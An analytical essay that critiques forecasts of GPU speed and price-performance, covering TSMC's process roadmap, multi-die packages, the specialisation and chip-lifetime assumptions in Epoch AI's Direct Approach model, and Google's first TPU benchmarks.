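Process names used to track the dimensions of a transistor, but they no longer measure any part of it. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu concede that process size "seems to be a made-up term". They used it anyway because it had correlated strongly with the smallest real dimension of transistors and they had few data points for GPUs whose transistors have fins. These are reasonable grounds for using process size to fit a model to past chips, but they don't justify comparing process names with a physical limit in nanometres.

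The plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's and AMD's leading chips, show how much the names of chip generations overstate the shrinking of transistors. TSMC's current generation is N2, or "2 nm". Its successor A14, or "1.4 nm", is due in 2028, a date the company repeated in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). If these names were lengths, A14 would fit twice as many transistors into the same area. The actual gain in density is 1.2 times, according to the table in *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. A13 follows in 2029 and, according to TSMC (2026), saves another 6% of area.

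Together these steps raise density by about 28% over the three years from 2026, or 8 to 9% a year. The fitted trend in process size implies 34% a year if process size is read as a real length. Judged by its name, A14 will fall below the model's median limit of 1.5 nm in 2028, but the features of ordinary transistors can still measure tens of nanometres, according to a 2023 essay on hardware limits in the magazine Asterisk. Transistors per square millimetre would have been a better input than process size, and a model that used it would show growth slowing gradually, with no sharp kink around 2030.

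TSMC's other planned processes bring smaller gains:

- N2U, a refinement of the 2 nm process due in 2028, fits in 2 to 3% more logic than N2P, the version before it.
- A16 adds power wiring on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front. It is 7 to 10% denser than N2P and up to 10% faster.

A16 matters most for large AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reported in April that A16 had been delayed to 2027. By November, TSMC expected volume production to begin around the end of 2026 and the first chips to appear about a year later, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). NVIDIA is reportedly the first customer, for its Feynman GPUs.

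When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wrote, the industry expected transistor density to grow slowly. They cite the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast in which shrinking levels off around 2028. They also cite a dissenting view from Veedrac, who argued in *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021) that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, with the upper end depending on whether manufacturers could stack circuits in layers. TSMC's plans to 2029 are much closer to the industry forecast, though they don't rule out large gains from stacking later.

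Denser chips also aren't necessarily cheaper per transistor. 凤凰网 reports that wafer prices may rise by up to 20% next year, and a 20% rise would cancel A14's entire gain in density. The cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to industry figures cited in Asterisk. Price-performance has still grown by about 30% a year since then, which is hard to explain unless designers got much more arithmetic out of each transistor or sellers accepted thinner margins. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's assumption of constant prices needs as much scrutiny as their physical limits.

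### Recent chips and the lower end of the plateau

The following table gives data-sheet FP32 speeds, excluding the tensor cores. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the third column counts only the dies that do the main arithmetic.

| Chip | Launched | Compute dies | FP32 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Speed per compute die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 1 | 67 | 67 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 8 | 163 | 20 |
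| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 2 | 75 | 38 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 2025 | 1 | 105 | 105 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 2 | 75 | 38 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 8 | 157 | 20 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 130 | 65 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 8 | 315 | 39 |

Five of these chips exceed 100 trillion FLOP/s, the lower end of the plateau. The B200 and B300 fall below it on all the published figures. NVIDIA lists 600 trillion for a board with eight of either, or 75 trillion each. Epoch AI's table, cited earlier, gives the B200 62 trillion, and Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on computer hardware, lists 80 trillion for a high-power version of the B300. The fastest chip in the table is the MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026. At 315 trillion FLOP/s, it is halfway between the two ends of the projected range on a logarithmic scale.

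This is consistent with the projection, which allowed for a plateau anywhere up to 1e15. If a whole package of dies counts as one GPU, however, it rules out the simulated trajectories that level off near the bottom of the projection's range. If each die counts as a separate GPU, the RTX 5090 is the only chip in the table above 1e14, and it exceeds that speed by just 5%.

Speeds have also risen both faster and slower than the projected doubling every 2.69 years. AMD (2024) lists 47.9 trillion FLOP/s for the MI250X, which came out in late 2021. The MI455X is 6.6 times as fast, compared with a projected 3.4 times. Nearly all of the difference is because AMD doubled the FP32 operations each compute unit can do per cycle when it introduced the MI300X. Core counts do not reflect such a change. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs fell behind the trend. Rubin is 1.9 times as fast as the H100, which came out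 about four years earlier, compared with a projected 2.8 times.

### Several dies in one package

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that GPUs would stay about the same size and did not account for stacking. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, called a reticle, which caps the size of an ordinary die. Manufacturers now get around this cap by joining dies. NVIDIA connects two reticle-sized dies in the B300 with a link that carries 10 trillion bytes per second, so that software can treat them as one GPU. AMD also stacks dies in the MI455X. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, the chip has two base dies side by side, each with four compute dies bonded on top.

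TSMC now produces packages with an area of 5.5 reticles. It plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory, and a 40-reticle system for 2029. Ten dies like the one in the RTX 5090 would reach 1.05e15 FLOP/s, just above the top of the projected plateau, without smaller transistors. The plateau therefore applies to a single die, and a GPU with enough dies can exceed it.

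Hobbhahn and Besiroglu anticipated the objection about size and gave three replies. The strongest is that a larger GPU costs more, so its FLOP/s per dollar hardly changes. This also applies to packages of several dies, though a package that replaces several separate GPUs may save some money on servers and cabling.

They also argued that their model already covers the growth in chip area, because the number of cores grew faster than transistors shrank. They report that the number of cores doubled every 2.70 years and the square of process size halved every 3.23 years. But they also report that process size halved every 4.76 years, which means its square halved every 2.38 years. With that correction, transistors shrank faster than the number of cores grew, so the argument fails.

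The remaining reply relies on Pollack's rule, which holds that performance grows with the square root of area, so a chip ten times as large would be only about three times as fast. The rule applies when designers make a single processor core more complex. GPUs grow by adding cores, and the fitted equation gives 8.3 times the speed for ten times as many cores.

Heat is a more serious obstacle to large packages and tall stacks. The model has no separate term for it, although Hobbhahn and Besiroglu note that some of the published size limits already take heat into account. TechPowerUp lists the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so ten such cards draw 5.75 kilowatts, about four times as much as the 1,400-watt B300. Stacking makes cooling harder because the same surface has to carry away the heat of several layers. Asterisk suggested in 2023 that heat might prevent even memory stacks from growing beyond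 12 layers. In the MI455X, each compute die sits on a die for cache and communication, so only one layer does the main arithmetic. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies from 2029.

### Where the transistors went

Each of the two dies in NVIDIA's Rubin delivers 65 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, slightly less than the single die of the H100 four years earlier. Yet Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, or 168 billion per die, while the H100 has about 80 billion. NVIDIA used the extra transistors mainly for circuits that suit AI work better than general-purpose cores do.

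The same choice undermines the model's second limit, which assumes that designers will shrink cores to about 1.35 million transistors each. The RTX 5090 has 4.2 million transistors per core, based on the total of 92 billion in The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 GPU Family Specifications*. The B300 has 208 billion transistors and 20,480 cores, or about 10 million per core. These ratios include the tensor cores, caches and everything else on the chip. Rubin's transistors would be enough for about 250,000 cores of 1.35 million each, for which the equation predicts nearly 7e14 FLOP/s at 3 nm, five times Rubin's actual FP32 speed. This extrapolates the equation far beyond the chips it is based on, but it suggests that FP32 speeds are well below what current transistors allow, because AI customers want something other than FP32 speed.

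They want fast matrix multiplication, which the projection leaves out. NVIDIA lists 4e15 FLOP/s for Rubin's tensor cores in BF16, four times the upper end of the plateau and 31 times the chip's FP32 speed. On the H100, the ratio of BF16 tensor core speed to FP32 speed was 15. The term "FP32 speed" has also become less clear, since NVIDIA quotes a separate figure of 4e14 FLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication on Rubin, which it gets by using the tensor cores to emulate 32-bit arithmetic.

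Hobbhahn and Besiroglu treated specialised hardware and stacking as departures from the GPUs they were modelling, and made no predictions about either. They expected the size limit to matter anyway, because manufacturers have invested heavily in the current kind of transistor and because smaller transistors would also help specialised or stacked chips. That argument still holds, because tensor cores are made of the same transistors and only a limited number fit on a die. But a forecaster who starts from the FP32 plateau has to estimate separately how much more AI work designers can get from each transistor.

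## The Direct Approach model: a growth rate and a 250-fold cap for specialisation

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model adds specialisation to the FP32 projection using a growth rate and a cap. The extra gain is a multiplier that starts at 1 in 2022 and, in a typical run of the model, grows by about 26% a year until it reaches 250. At that pace it reaches the cap in 2046, so the growth rate matters much more than the cap for forecasts for the 2020s.

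The model forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did if people used it widely. Epoch AI runs the model many times and draws the uncertain inputs at random each time. In each run, developers can train transformative AI in any year when

A × I × F > T.

I is the money spent on the largest training run and F is FLOP per dollar, so I × F is the computation that developers can afford. A is a multiplier for better algorithms. It converts I × F into "effective FLOP", the computation that developers would have needed for the same result with 2023 algorithms. T is the effective FLOP that transformative AI requires. Epoch AI derives T from a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's prediction error to its size and amount of training data. With the default inputs, the Direct Approach model gives a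 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median arrival year of 2029. Epoch AI presents these results as an illustration of what extrapolation predicts, not as its overall view.

### Three equations for FLOP per dollar

The model calculates F in three steps. The equations below correct two slips in the printed version. Both slips are explained in a later subsection.

H(t) = E(t) × 10^(the smaller of h × (t − 2022) and log10 250)

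L(t) = 1.2 ÷ (r(t) + 0.1)

F(t) = H(t) × L(t) × 31,536,000 ÷ 5,000

E(t) is Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's projection for the fastest GPUs, whose FP32 speed doubles every 2.69 years until transistors reach their limits. h is the growth rate of specialisation in OOM a year. H(t) is the speed of a top chip in year t with specialisation included, and r(t) is the growth in that speed over the past year, as a fraction. L(t) is the chip's lifetime in years, and 31,536,000 converts it to seconds. Dividing by a price of 5,000 dollars gives FLOP per dollar.

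These equations have no term for utilisation. A few months earlier, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) had calculated FLOP per dollar as price-performance × utilisation × replacement time, holding utilisation at 35% and replacement time at two years. The Direct Approach lets the lifetime vary and includes utilisation in the price.

### The growth rate and the year the cap binds

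Epoch AI turned values for h from an internal poll into a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of h follows a bell curve with a mean of −2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.715. The median of h is therefore e^(−2.30), or 0.10 OOM a year. An 80% range covers 1.28 standard deviations either side of that mean, so h runs from e^(−3.22) to e^(−1.38), or 0.04 to 0.25 OOM a year. This is equivalent to growth of 10% to 78% a year.

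| Growth rate h (OOM a year) | Gain by 2026 | Gain by 2030 | Year the gain reaches 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (low end of the 80% range) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2082 |
| 0.10 (median) | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2046 |
| 0.25 (high end of the 80% range) | 10 | 100 | 2032 |

The gain by 2030 is 10^(8h), and the cap takes effect once h × (t − 2022) reaches log10 250, which is 2.40. The gain reaches the cap by 2030 only if h is at least 0.30, which has a probability of about 6% under the model's distribution. The probability of reaching the cap rises to 35% by 2040 and 59% by 2050. A cap of 25 would leave the median gain in 2030 at 6.3 and would affect only 22% of runs by then. By contrast, doubling h from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the gain in 2030 from 6.3 to 40. The cap therefore mainly affects forecasts for the middle of the century, and setting it at 100 or 1,000 would make little difference to a forecast for 2030.

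Even the growth rate of specialisation has a limited effect on the date of transformative AI, because the other inputs grow faster. In the main text of the model's page, spending on the largest training run grows by 146% to 246% a year, or roughly 0.47 orders of magnitude (OOM) at the midpoint. Algorithms add about 0.27 OOM a year at typical values, and the baseline speed of chips adds 0.11. With another 0.10 from specialisation, effective FLOP grows by about 0.95 OOM a year, so specialisation supplies roughly a tenth of the growth. The low and high specialisation gains for 2030 differ by 1.7 OOM, which is less than two years of total growth.

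The inputs that determine T can move the forecast much further. *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), a study of the model by the research group Convergence Analysis, varied the "slowdown factor", which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell an AI's writing from an expert's. Narrowing the factor's 80% range from 6.6–433 to 2–5 moved the median arrival of transformative AI from 2033, the default at the time, to 2076.

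### Chip lifetime and the benefit of stagnation

The lifetime rule, L = 1.2 ÷ (r + 0.1), accounts for owners replacing chips sooner when better ones appear quickly. If speed grows by 30% a year, a chip lasts 1.2 ÷ 0.4 = 3 years. If chips stop improving, it lasts 1.2 ÷ 0.1 = 12 years. A fall in growth from 30% a year to zero therefore quadruples FLOP per dollar through longer lifetime alone. With a constant lifetime, speed growth of 30% a year would take more than five years to produce the same gain.

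Epoch AI gives no derivation of the rule, but it resembles a result in another of its reports. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer who must finish training a model by a fixed date T and has to decide on a date S to buy chips and start. Waiting gives access to better chips but leaves less time to use them. The computation per dollar is H(S) × (T − S), where H(S) is the price-performance of the chips on sale at S. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, this product is largest when

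T − S = 1 ÷ g.

The trend in the 470 graphics cards gives g = 0.281, so the best run lasts 3.55 years. The lifetime rule gives 2.8 years for the same growth rate. Both answers shrink as progress speeds up. If progress stops, the length of the best run, 1 ÷ g, becomes infinite, but the lifetime rule gives 12 years because its 0.1 term acts like a constant rate of wear. The deadline problem is only an analogy, since it concerns when to buy a chip rather than when to throw one away.

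The rule seems to make lifetimes too short when progress is fast. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs grew by 62% a year between 2007 and 2025, and at that rate the rule gives a lifetime of only 1.7 years. Epoch AI has measured the "frontier lifespan" of AI chips, the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. For the five NVIDIA designs from the V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range 2.3 to 4.5 years. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

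Frontier lifespan differs slightly from the lifetime in the model. A laboratory that buys a chip two years after its release gets fewer years of frontier use from it. But a chip can keep running smaller models long after its last frontier training run, so its working life may be well over 3.9 years. Goedecke, who writes a technology blog, reports that the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, claimed in February 2026 that AWS had never retired a server with A100s, a chip from 2020. Google has also claimed to have eight-year-old TPUs in full use. Both companies benefit from a reputation for durable hardware, so these claims are weak evidence on their own, though they are consistent with the measured lifespans.

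The V100 came out in 2017, so neither it nor any later chip is old enough to test the 12-year figure. An H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. That is once in 5.7 years of continuous use, or about twice in 12 years. Some failures need only a restart or a repair, so 12 years is possible, but the model includes no cost for failures.

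It also leaves out the cost of electricity, which matters more as chips last longer. Cottier and colleagues estimated that energy made up 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy. If the hardware lasted four times as long, its cost per computation would fall from 91% to about 23% of the original total, while energy would stay at 9%. Computation per dollar of total cost would then rise roughly threefold instead of fourfold.

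A long chip lifetime also creates a problem for the forecast because, in the comparison with T, the model counts only the part of each chip's life that a training run uses. A 100-day run uses 2.3% of a 12-year life, so someone has to own $44 worth of chips for every dollar that the model counts as spent on the run. Epoch AI limits spending on one run to a median of 0.14% of world output. A run at that limit would need chips worth about 6% of a year's world output, and their owners would have to find other work for them for the remaining years. The purchase may be feasible if other companies want to rent the chips, and a forecaster who counts a fourfold gain from stagnation is assuming that they will.

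### A worked run

The following run shows how the three equations interact. It starts from the 4e17 FLOP per dollar that Epoch AI chose for 2023 and uses the median h of 0.10, with a simplified baseline speed that doubles every 2.69 years until 2033 and then stays flat.

| Year | Baseline speed (2023 = 1) | Specialisation gain since 2022 | Growth in speed over the past year | Lifetime in years | FLOP per dollar |
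|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1.3 | 63% | 1.6 | 4.0e17 |
| 2030 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 63% | 1.6 | 1.2e19 |
| 2033 | 13 | 13 | 63% | 1.6 | 5.3e19 |
| 2034 | 13 | 16 | 26% | 3.3 | 1.3e20 |
| 2046 | 13 | 250 | 25% | 3.4 | 2.2e21 |
| 2047 | 13 | 250 | 0% | 12 | 7.6e21 |

FLOP per dollar rises 30-fold between 2023 and 2030, with slightly more of the gain coming from the baseline than from specialisation. It then jumps twice because chips have longer lifetimes when progress slows. In 2034 chips are only 26% faster than the year before, but their lifetime doubles, so FLOP per dollar grows 2.6-fold. In 2047 chips don't improve at all, but a longer lifetime raises FLOP per dollar 3.5-fold. Over the whole run, longer lifetimes multiply FLOP per dollar by 7.3, more than specialisation does by 2030.

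The lifetime rule also reduces the effect of h on FLOP per dollar. By 2030, a chip with h = 0.25 is 48 times as fast as one with h = 0.04, but its lifetime is 0.9 years rather than 2.3, so its FLOP per dollar is only 18 times as high. In 2023, the run with faster specialisation has less FLOP per dollar because its chips become obsolete sooner.

The jump in 2047 comes partly from the way the model imposes the cap. For its other limits, Epoch AI uses a smooth function,

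κ(v, l) = l × (1 − e^(−v/l)),

where v is the value without a limit and l is the limit. When v is small, κ is almost equal to v. When v equals the limit, κ has reached 63% of it, and it creeps up from there. Spending and algorithmic progress both follow this curve, but specialisation grows at full speed until the year it hits 250 and then stops dead. Under the smooth function, the median gain in 2030 would be 6.2 instead of 6.3, so the hard cap makes no practical difference in the 2020s. In the 2040s it matters, because a gradual approach to the cap would also lengthen chip lifetimes gradually.

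### Two slips in the printed equations

In the appendix, Epoch AI's equation for H(t) has "max" where a cap requires "min". Taken literally, the equation would set the gain from specialisation at 250-fold from the start, hold it there until 2046 in the median run, and then let it grow without limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's formula for the number of cores contains the same reversal of "max" and "min".

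The other slip is in the formula for a chip's lifetime. The printed denominator is 0.1 plus the ratio of this year's speed to last year's, which is 1.3 when speed grows by 30%. A footnote on the same page defines r as the growth rate, which is 0.3. With the ratio, a chip would last 0.86 years at 30% growth and 1.09 years at zero growth. Stagnation would then raise FLOP per dollar by only 27%, and the footnote's example lifetimes of three and 12 years would be wrong.

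Copying both equations also gives a very different level of price-performance. With the A100's FP32 speed as the baseline, they give about 2.6e19 FLOP per dollar in 2023, 66 times the 4e17 that Epoch AI says the model produces.

Epoch AI publishes the interactive model's code on GitHub, in the repository "timelines-direct-approach". The stated level of 4e17 is good evidence that this code takes the smaller value in the equation for H(t), since no reasonable baseline speed could make up for a factor of 250. It is weaker evidence about the lifetime, because using the ratio instead of the growth rate changes the median run's 2023 result by a factor of only about 2.4, which the choice of price could account for. The footnote's examples are a better reason to prefer the growth rate, but they show what Epoch AI intended rather than what the code does. Anyone who reuses the model should check both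 lines in the repository.

The appendix is out of date in other places too. It samples annual spending growth from a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3%, which gives an 80% range of 34% to 91%. Epoch AI replaced this range in October 2023, according to its list of updates. The appendix's range for algorithmic progress, 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year, predates a July 2023 update.

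Epoch AI's separate Python notebook can't replace the repository. Convergence Analysis found that the notebook's workings and results don't fully match the interactive model, and suspected that the two make different assumptions about T. The notebook gave a median arrival of 2054, compared with 2033 in the interactive version. The page now shows 2029, so a reference to "the Direct Approach forecast" is ambiguous unless it names the version.

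### Why a 5,000-dollar chip gives a reasonable answer

The 5,000 dollars in the model is a calibration constant that Epoch AI chose so that F would equal 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, which it considered in line with what GPUs achieved in large training runs. Actual AI chips cost more. The H100 cost about 30,000 dollars in 2023, and AI chips cost "tens of thousands of dollars each" according to an overview that Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

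We can work backwards from that number to the speed of the chip. At 5,000 dollars, 4e17 FLOP per dollar means 2e21 operations per chip. Spread over three years, that is

2e21 ÷ 9.46e7 ≈ 2.1e13 FLOP/s,

close to the 1.95e13 that NVIDIA lists for the A100 in FP32. The model's chip of 2023 therefore looks like an A100 running on its general-purpose cores, at full utilisation and for a fraction of what AI chips cost.

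Developers of large models use the tensor cores instead, which are 16 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 3.1e14 FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation they achieve 1.1e14 FLOP/s, five times the speed implied by the Direct Approach model. At this speed and over the same three years, an A100 would provide 4e17 FLOP per dollar if it cost about 26,000 dollars. This is also five times the price in the model, so the model's low speed and low price cancel out.

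The resulting level holds up well against the H100. In the earlier worked example, an H100 with its share of servers and networking provided 5.4e17 FLOP per dollar over three years, only a third more than the model's figure. But the level is right only as long as nobody corrects one half of the calculation without the other:

| Change to the model's chip of 2023 | FLOP per dollar over three years |
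|---|---|
| None | 4e17 |
| Price of an H100 (30,000 dollars), same speed | 6.7e16 |
| Peak BF16 speed of an H100, same price | 1.9e19 |
| Both | 3.1e18 |
| Both, with 35% utilisation | 1.1e18 |

The second and third rows differ by a factor of about 280, more than the entire cap on specialisation.

Starting values from the same organisation can differ just as much. Sevilla and colleagues assumed a price-performance of 6.3e10 FLOP/s per dollar for 2022, but 2.1e13 FLOP/s for 5,000 dollars is 4.2e9 FLOP/s per dollar, a fifteenth as much. The higher figure is close to the FP32 value of the best gaming card in Epoch AI's 2023 survey, about 6.7e10. The starting value doesn't affect their result, because the best length of a training run depends only on the growth rate. In the Direct Approach, a starting value 15 times too high would move every threshold to an earlier date.

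The match with the A100 also depends on the three-year lifetime. In the median run, specialisation raises the growth in speed to 63% a year, and the rule then gives a lifetime of 1.6 years. With that lifetime, the chip needs 3.9e13 FLOP/s, twice the A100's FP32 speed, to reach the same 4e17 FLOP per dollar. Since h varies between runs, a fixed price can reproduce 4e17 exactly for only one value of h.

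### A price that never changes

Epoch AI uses the same constant of 5,000 dollars for every future year, so it could give the right level in 2023 and the wrong one later. Keeping it fixed is nearly right for graphics cards in general, since the prices of Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 470 cards rose by only about 2% a year. Prices of the data-centre GPUs that AI companies buy have not followed this pattern.

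In the median run, speed grows by 63% a year, almost exactly the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. But the prices of those GPUs rose by 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 41%. From 2023 to 2030, growth of 63% a year gives a 30-fold gain, while growth of 41% gives an 11-fold gain. The model holds price constant, so if the historical trends in speed and price both continued, its figure for 2030 would be nearly three times too high. That error is larger than the one that leaving out specialisation would cause if the gain from specialisation were at the low end of its range.

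The error could also go the other way, because NVIDIA's prices include a large profit that competition could reduce. The model cannot represent either case, because changing the price changes it for all years at once.

### Overlap with algorithmic progress

Epoch AI lists parallelism, memory optimisation, "data specialization" and quantisation (using fewer bits for each number) as sources of specialisation gains. It defines algorithmic progress as improvements in algorithms and AI model design that reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance. The two categories seem to overlap, because developers can implement several of the listed sources of specialisation gains in software.

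Whether the model double-counts some gains depends on how one measures algorithmic progress. Training a model in 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit takes the same number of multiplications, but each one costs less. If one measures algorithmic progress by counting operations, this gain appears only under specialisation. The same goes for a program that fetches data from memory more efficiently, since it raises utilisation without removing any operations. If one measures algorithmic progress in dollars or hours of GPU time, both gains count as algorithmic progress, and the model counts them again under specialisation.

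Sparsity can cause double counting even when one counts operations. Suppose that developers set half of a model's weights to zero in a pattern that the chip can skip. They can say that the model now needs half as many multiplications and call the gain algorithmic progress, or they can count the skipped multiplications as done, as NVIDIA does in its sparse peak speeds, and call it specialisation. If a forecast includes the gain in both A and F, multiplying them would count the same doubling twice.

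If the entire median specialisation gain were also counted as algorithmic progress, the model would overestimate effective FLOP in 2030 by a factor of 6.3, equal to only about ten months of growth at its total rate. The true overlap is presumably much smaller, because most of the gain has to come from the chips themselves. Better memory use and parallelism can at most raise utilisation from 35% to 100%, a factor of 2.9.

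### How good is the polled growth rate?

The growth rate, h, is the part of the specialisation estimate that matters most for the 2020s, and it has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based the cap on published comparisons between Google's TPUs and GPUs, but it reports only that the values for h came from an internal poll. It also used a poll for algorithmic progress at first, then replaced it in July 2023 with an estimate from computer vision. Its list of updates includes no such change for specialisation.

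Figures for NVIDIA's chips allow a rough check. An eightfold jump from tensor cores added about 0.074 OOM a year to an 18-year trend, as calculated in the earlier section on price records. More recently, the ratio of BF16 tensor speed to FP32 speed rose from 15 on the H100 to 31 on Rubin four years later, which is 0.08 OOM a year before any gain from formats shorter than 16 bits. Both rates are slightly below the median of 0.10 and well inside the 80% range.

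The high end of the range looks too optimistic as a long-run rate. With h = 0.25, a chip's total speed grows by 0.36 OOM a year. Epoch AI converts Huang's law to only 0.279 OOM a year, even though that law counts the switch to shorter number formats. The distribution still gives a 10% chance that h is above 0.25, and model runs with those values produce gains of 100-fold or more by 2030.

Checking h alone can also make the model look more accurate than it is, because transistors used for specialisation are not available to raise baseline speed. Rubin fell behind the baseline projection in FP32 for that reason, so the product of h and baseline speed is a fairer test. In the median run, baseline speed grows 2.8-fold from 2022 to 2026 and specialisation contributes a further factor of 2.5, for a combined factor of 7.0. Rubin's BF16 tensor speed is 4.0 times the H100's. To match the median run,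 shorter number formats and better use of memory would have to supply another factor of about 1.7.

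## Google's TPU and the measured returns to specialised chips

Epoch AI gives its evidence for the 250-fold cap in the Direct Approach in one footnote. It writes there that the first version of Google's TPU ran 15 to 30 times as fast as a GPU of its time, and that later versions such as TPU v3 added roughly another factor of ten. Multiplying these gives a range of 150 to 300, which includes 250, though Epoch AI doesn't show the multiplication. The footnote also includes a lower estimate, that more tensor cores and shorter number formats could together raise performance 10- to 100-fold. The published measurements fit the lower estimate better. The first TPU was on average 13 to 15 times as fast as a GPU, and much of that lead came from features that GPUs have since adopted.

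### A grid of multipliers

Google started the TPU project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computation its data centres needed. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the goal was ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and that the team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. The chip handled only inference (running a trained neural network), and Google went on buying GPUs for training.

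The core of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 units, or 65,536 in total. In each clock cycle, every unit can multiply two 8-bit integers and add the product to a running sum. At 700 million cycles per second, the peak speed is

65,536 × 2 × 7e8 ≈ 9.2e13,

or 92 trillion integer operations per second.

Engineers call this layout a systolic array, because data moves through it in regular pulses. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) describes the cycles for a grid of N by N units. The chip first loads one weight into each unit. In the first cycle, the top unit of the first column multiplies its weight by the first input and passes the product down. In the next cycle, the unit below multiplies its own weight by the second input, adds the number it received and passes the sum on. After N cycles, the bottom unit puts out a finished result,

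y1 = w11 × a1 + w12 × a2 + … + w1N × aN.

The second column works on the same inputs one cycle later, with its own weights, and produces y2. A batch of B inputs takes 2N + B cycles, which is 712 cycles for 200 inputs on Google's grid. Filling and emptying the grid takes most of that time. The TPU avoids much of this waste by sending each batch in directly behind the last, so in steady operation 200 inputs take about 200 cycles.

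This layout saves energy because the grid reads each input once and uses it in 256 columns, and reading a large on-chip memory uses much more power than arithmetic. The chip also has 28 MiB (about 29 million bytes) of on-chip memory, 3.5 times as much as the GPU in Google's comparison, so intermediate results normally stay on the chip. Control circuits take up only 2% of the die because the TPU has no caches or hardware for predicting the next instruction. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) compares three parallel designs, including a GPU, and finds that multipliers sit closest together in a systolic array.

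Jouppi and colleagues modelled a larger grid, with 512 by 512 units, and found that average performance fell slightly. One of Google's networks uses a 600 by 600 matrix, which the real grid covers in nine passes taking 18 microseconds in total. The larger grid needs only four passes, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds, and much of the grid is idle.

### Where the 15 and the 30 come from

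Google tested six of its own applications, which made up 95% of the TPU's work. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks in which every unit connects to the whole previous layer), two were LSTMs (networks for sequences such as text) and two were convolutional networks (CNNs, used mainly for images). Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell server processor and one of the two dies on NVIDIA's K80 GPU card.

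| Application | Share of TPU use | TPU speed relative to one K80 die | TPU speed relative to the Intel processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% with MLP1 | 16.7 | 41.0 |
| MLP1 | | 60.0 | 18.5 |
| LSTM0 | 29% with LSTM1 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| LSTM1 | | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| CNN0 | 5% with CNN1 | 25.4 | 40.3 |
| CNN1 | | 26.3 | 71.0 |
| Geometric mean | | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| Mean weighted by use | | 15.3 | 29.2 |

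The 30 in "15 to 30 times" therefore comes from the comparison with the Intel processor. The abstract gives the range relative to a "contemporary GPU or CPU", but Epoch AI's footnote leaves out the CPU. Using only the GPU figures lowers the product on which the cap is based from 150–300 to about 130–150.

Performance also varied widely between applications. On LSTM1 the TPU was no faster than the K80, because its cheap external memory supplied the weights too slowly. Across the six applications the TPU averaged 21.4 trillion operations per second, 23% of its peak.

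Part of the TPU's lead over the K80 came from a time limit. The developers of MLP0 required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Chips work most efficiently on large batches, but large batches take longer to finish. Within the limit, the K80 could process only 16 requests at a time and answered 13,461 a second, 37% of its best rate. The TPU processed 200 at a time and answered 225,000 a second, 80% of its best rate. Without the limit, the TPU could answer 280,000 a second and the K80 36,465, which reduces the TPU's lead on MLP0 from 16.7 times to 7.7 times. Training has no such deadline, so 7.7 is more relevant to a forecast of training computation.

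Google kept its chip prices secret, so Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar. By that measure, a whole TPU server was 14 to 16 times as good as a K80 server, or 25 to 29 times as good after subtracting the power used by the host processors.

### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA complained that Google had compared the TPU with an old GPU, the K80. Ian Buck, who ran NVIDIA's accelerated computing business, said in The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* that the company had designed Kepler, the K80's generation, in 2009 for scientific computing. By 2017 NVIDIA was selling Pascal, two generations later. HEXUS reported a claim by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the Pascal-based P40 had 26 times the K80's inference performance, which would make the P40 about twice as fast as the TPU. The Next Platform's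 *Google Rounds Out Insight into TPU Architecture and Inference* also called the choice of the K80 baffling, since the card was better suited to training.

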